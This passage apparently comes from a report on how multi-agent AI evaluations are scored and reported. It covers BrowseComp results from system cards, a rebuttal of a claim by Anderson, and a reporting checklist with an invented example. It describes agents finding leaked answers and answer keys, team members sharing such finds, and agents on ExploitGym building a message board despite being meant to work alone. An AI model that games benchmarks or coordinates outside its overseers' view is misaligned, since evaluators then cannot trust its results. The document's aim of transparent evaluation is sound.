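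Anthropic ran these tests on a pre-release configuration with an unreleased effort setting and without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. It warns that the scores are useful for comparing harnesses but not as absolute measures of performance. The increase from 86.57% for the Opus 4.6 team to 93.6% also reflects changes to the model and the team's design.

| Information about BrowseComp | Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 cards | Opus 5 card |
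|---|---|---|
| Token limits | Single agent and orchestrator, with a context window for each subagent | Every agent |
| Actual use by the team | Not given | Cost, in charts |
| Flagged cases | Number for each configuration, though possibly incomplete | No number |
| Correction rule | Different for the single agent and the team | Same for both |
| List of blocked websites | Not included | Included in an appendix |

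The Opus 5 card is better on cost and consistency, but the older cards are more useful for measuring amplification because they include counts.

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026), Anderson claims that, apart from the Opus 5 card, the only multi-agent evaluation in system cards is Vending-Bench Arena, in which rival agents run vending machines. Anderson works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation between AI systems.

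That is incorrect. The Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 cards include team results on BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA, another search benchmark, and the Opus 4.8 card covers teams in BrowseComp and ProgramBench. But one developer published all these cards, and the tests mainly measure how well teams perform. Anderson's stronger argument is that current evaluations fail to measure how groups of agents tend to behave. The counts of unintended solutions for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 became public only because Anthropic had to correct its scores.

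The card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 came out in September 2026, after Anderson's post. In it, Anthropic compares Mythos 5.1 with Opus 5 on cyber evaluations that include ExploitGym, the benchmark on which OpenAI's agents built their message board. Given that history, readers of ExploitGym results need to know how the evaluator kept runs separate, even when each agent was supposed to work alone.

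### A reporting checklist

The next table is a completed report for an invented evaluation of 1,000 web-research questions, each run once in each configuration. All intervals are at the 95% level.

| Item | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | One agent in a loop | Orchestrator with subagents that report only to it |
| Agents per question | 1 | 3 to 5, including the orchestrator |
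| Token limit per question | 10 million | 10 million (2 million per agent) |
| Average tokens used per question | 1.1 million | 3.3 million, across all agents |
| Tools | Search, page fetches and code | The same for subagents, none for the orchestrator except starting subagents |
| Resources shared between runs | Search cache, reset after every 100 questions | The same, in separate environments |
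| Blocked sources | 14 websites, listed in an appendix | The same 14 |
| Planted cases that the review found | 45 of 50 | 43 of 50 |
| Flagged cases, confirmed by hand | 4 (0.4%, interval 0.1% to 1.0%) | 12 (1.2%, interval 0.6% to 2.1%) |
| Original score | 78.0% | 82.0% |
| Main score, with flagged answers as failures | 77.6% (interval 75.0% to 80.2%) | 80.8% (interval 78.4% to 83.2%) |
| Alternative score, with flagged questions repeated once without the leak | 77.8% | 81.5% |

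The report should also give the four counts needed for a paired analysis. Here, reviewers flagged 1 question in both configurations, 11 only in the team, 3 only in the single agent and 985 in neither.

Token limits and actual token use need separate rows. Both configurations in the example had a limit of 10 million tokens, but the team used three times as many tokens as the single agent. It also had three times as many flagged cases, so the rate per token was the same. Reporting only the limits would make token use look equal and suggest that interaction between the agents had caused the extra flagged cases.

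The evaluator should choose the rule for the main score before seeing the results, apply it to both configurations, and also publish the scores under at least one alternative rule. In the example, the team leads by 3.2 points under the main rule and 3.7 under the alternative. If the alternative rule would change the conclusion, its score should appear next to the main score, as in METR's report.

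A summary of the example could read: "The team gave unintended solutions to 12 of 1,000 questions and the single agent to 4, a ratio of 3 (95% interval 0.9 to 13). The team used three times as many tokens, and we didn't run a control with a matched token budget." This wording doesn't imply that communication caused the increase, or that the result would apply to a different team.

The text around such a table should include the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks, where this would not reveal the answers, because METR believes that both can affect how often a model cheats. It should also state who could change or block the publication. For example, METR discloses that OpenAI had to review and approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

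After publication, a dated correction should give the old and new scores, the number of affected runs in each configuration, and how those runs were treated. Anthropic's notes on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 include all of these, so outsiders can calculate the alternative scores.

### Applying a result to another configuration

A low rate of unexpected behaviour in a single agent is not enough evidence that a team is safe, because the team may make more attempts and its agents can share what they find.

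The BrowseComp counts show that single-agent results may be a poor guide to team results. The improved review flagged 9 additional answers from Sonnet 4.6 as a single agent and 3 from Opus 4.6, but 11 from each model's team. Based on the single-agent counts alone, one might have expected the Sonnet team to have three times as many cases as the Opus team. However, the numbers are small, and the single-agent counts may be incomplete. If both models had the same single-agent rate, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 9 to 3 about 15% of the time.

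A result from one team may not apply to a team of the same model that is organised differently. In the ten-agent Opus 5 team, any agent that finds an answer key can tell the other nine directly. In the alternative design, where a lead agent directs subagents, the lead can limit what each subagent knows by writing narrower instructions.

A team result is weak evidence about a single agent when the team's structure hides or prevents the behaviour. If an orchestrator rejects answers without a source, few of the team's final answers may come from leaks even if its subagents often open answer keys. A subagent that never sees the original question can't search for its exact wording. And an agent that must stop after 1 million tokens can't show what it would do after 9 million tokens of unsuccessful searching.

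Capability scores have the same limitation. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on self-hosted websites, Anthropic lists scores of 74.3% and 71.6% for two multi-agent systems and 68.0% for Opus 4.6 as a single agent. It warns that the scores are not directly comparable because the systems have different architectures.

Team members' individual transcripts can be more informative about how an agent behaves alone than the team's overall result. If a team member received the whole question and the same tools and instructions as an agent working alone, its work before the first message from another agent is equivalent to the start of a single-agent run. An evaluator can compare how often the behaviour appears in that part of the transcript with how often it appears at the same stage of single-agent runs.
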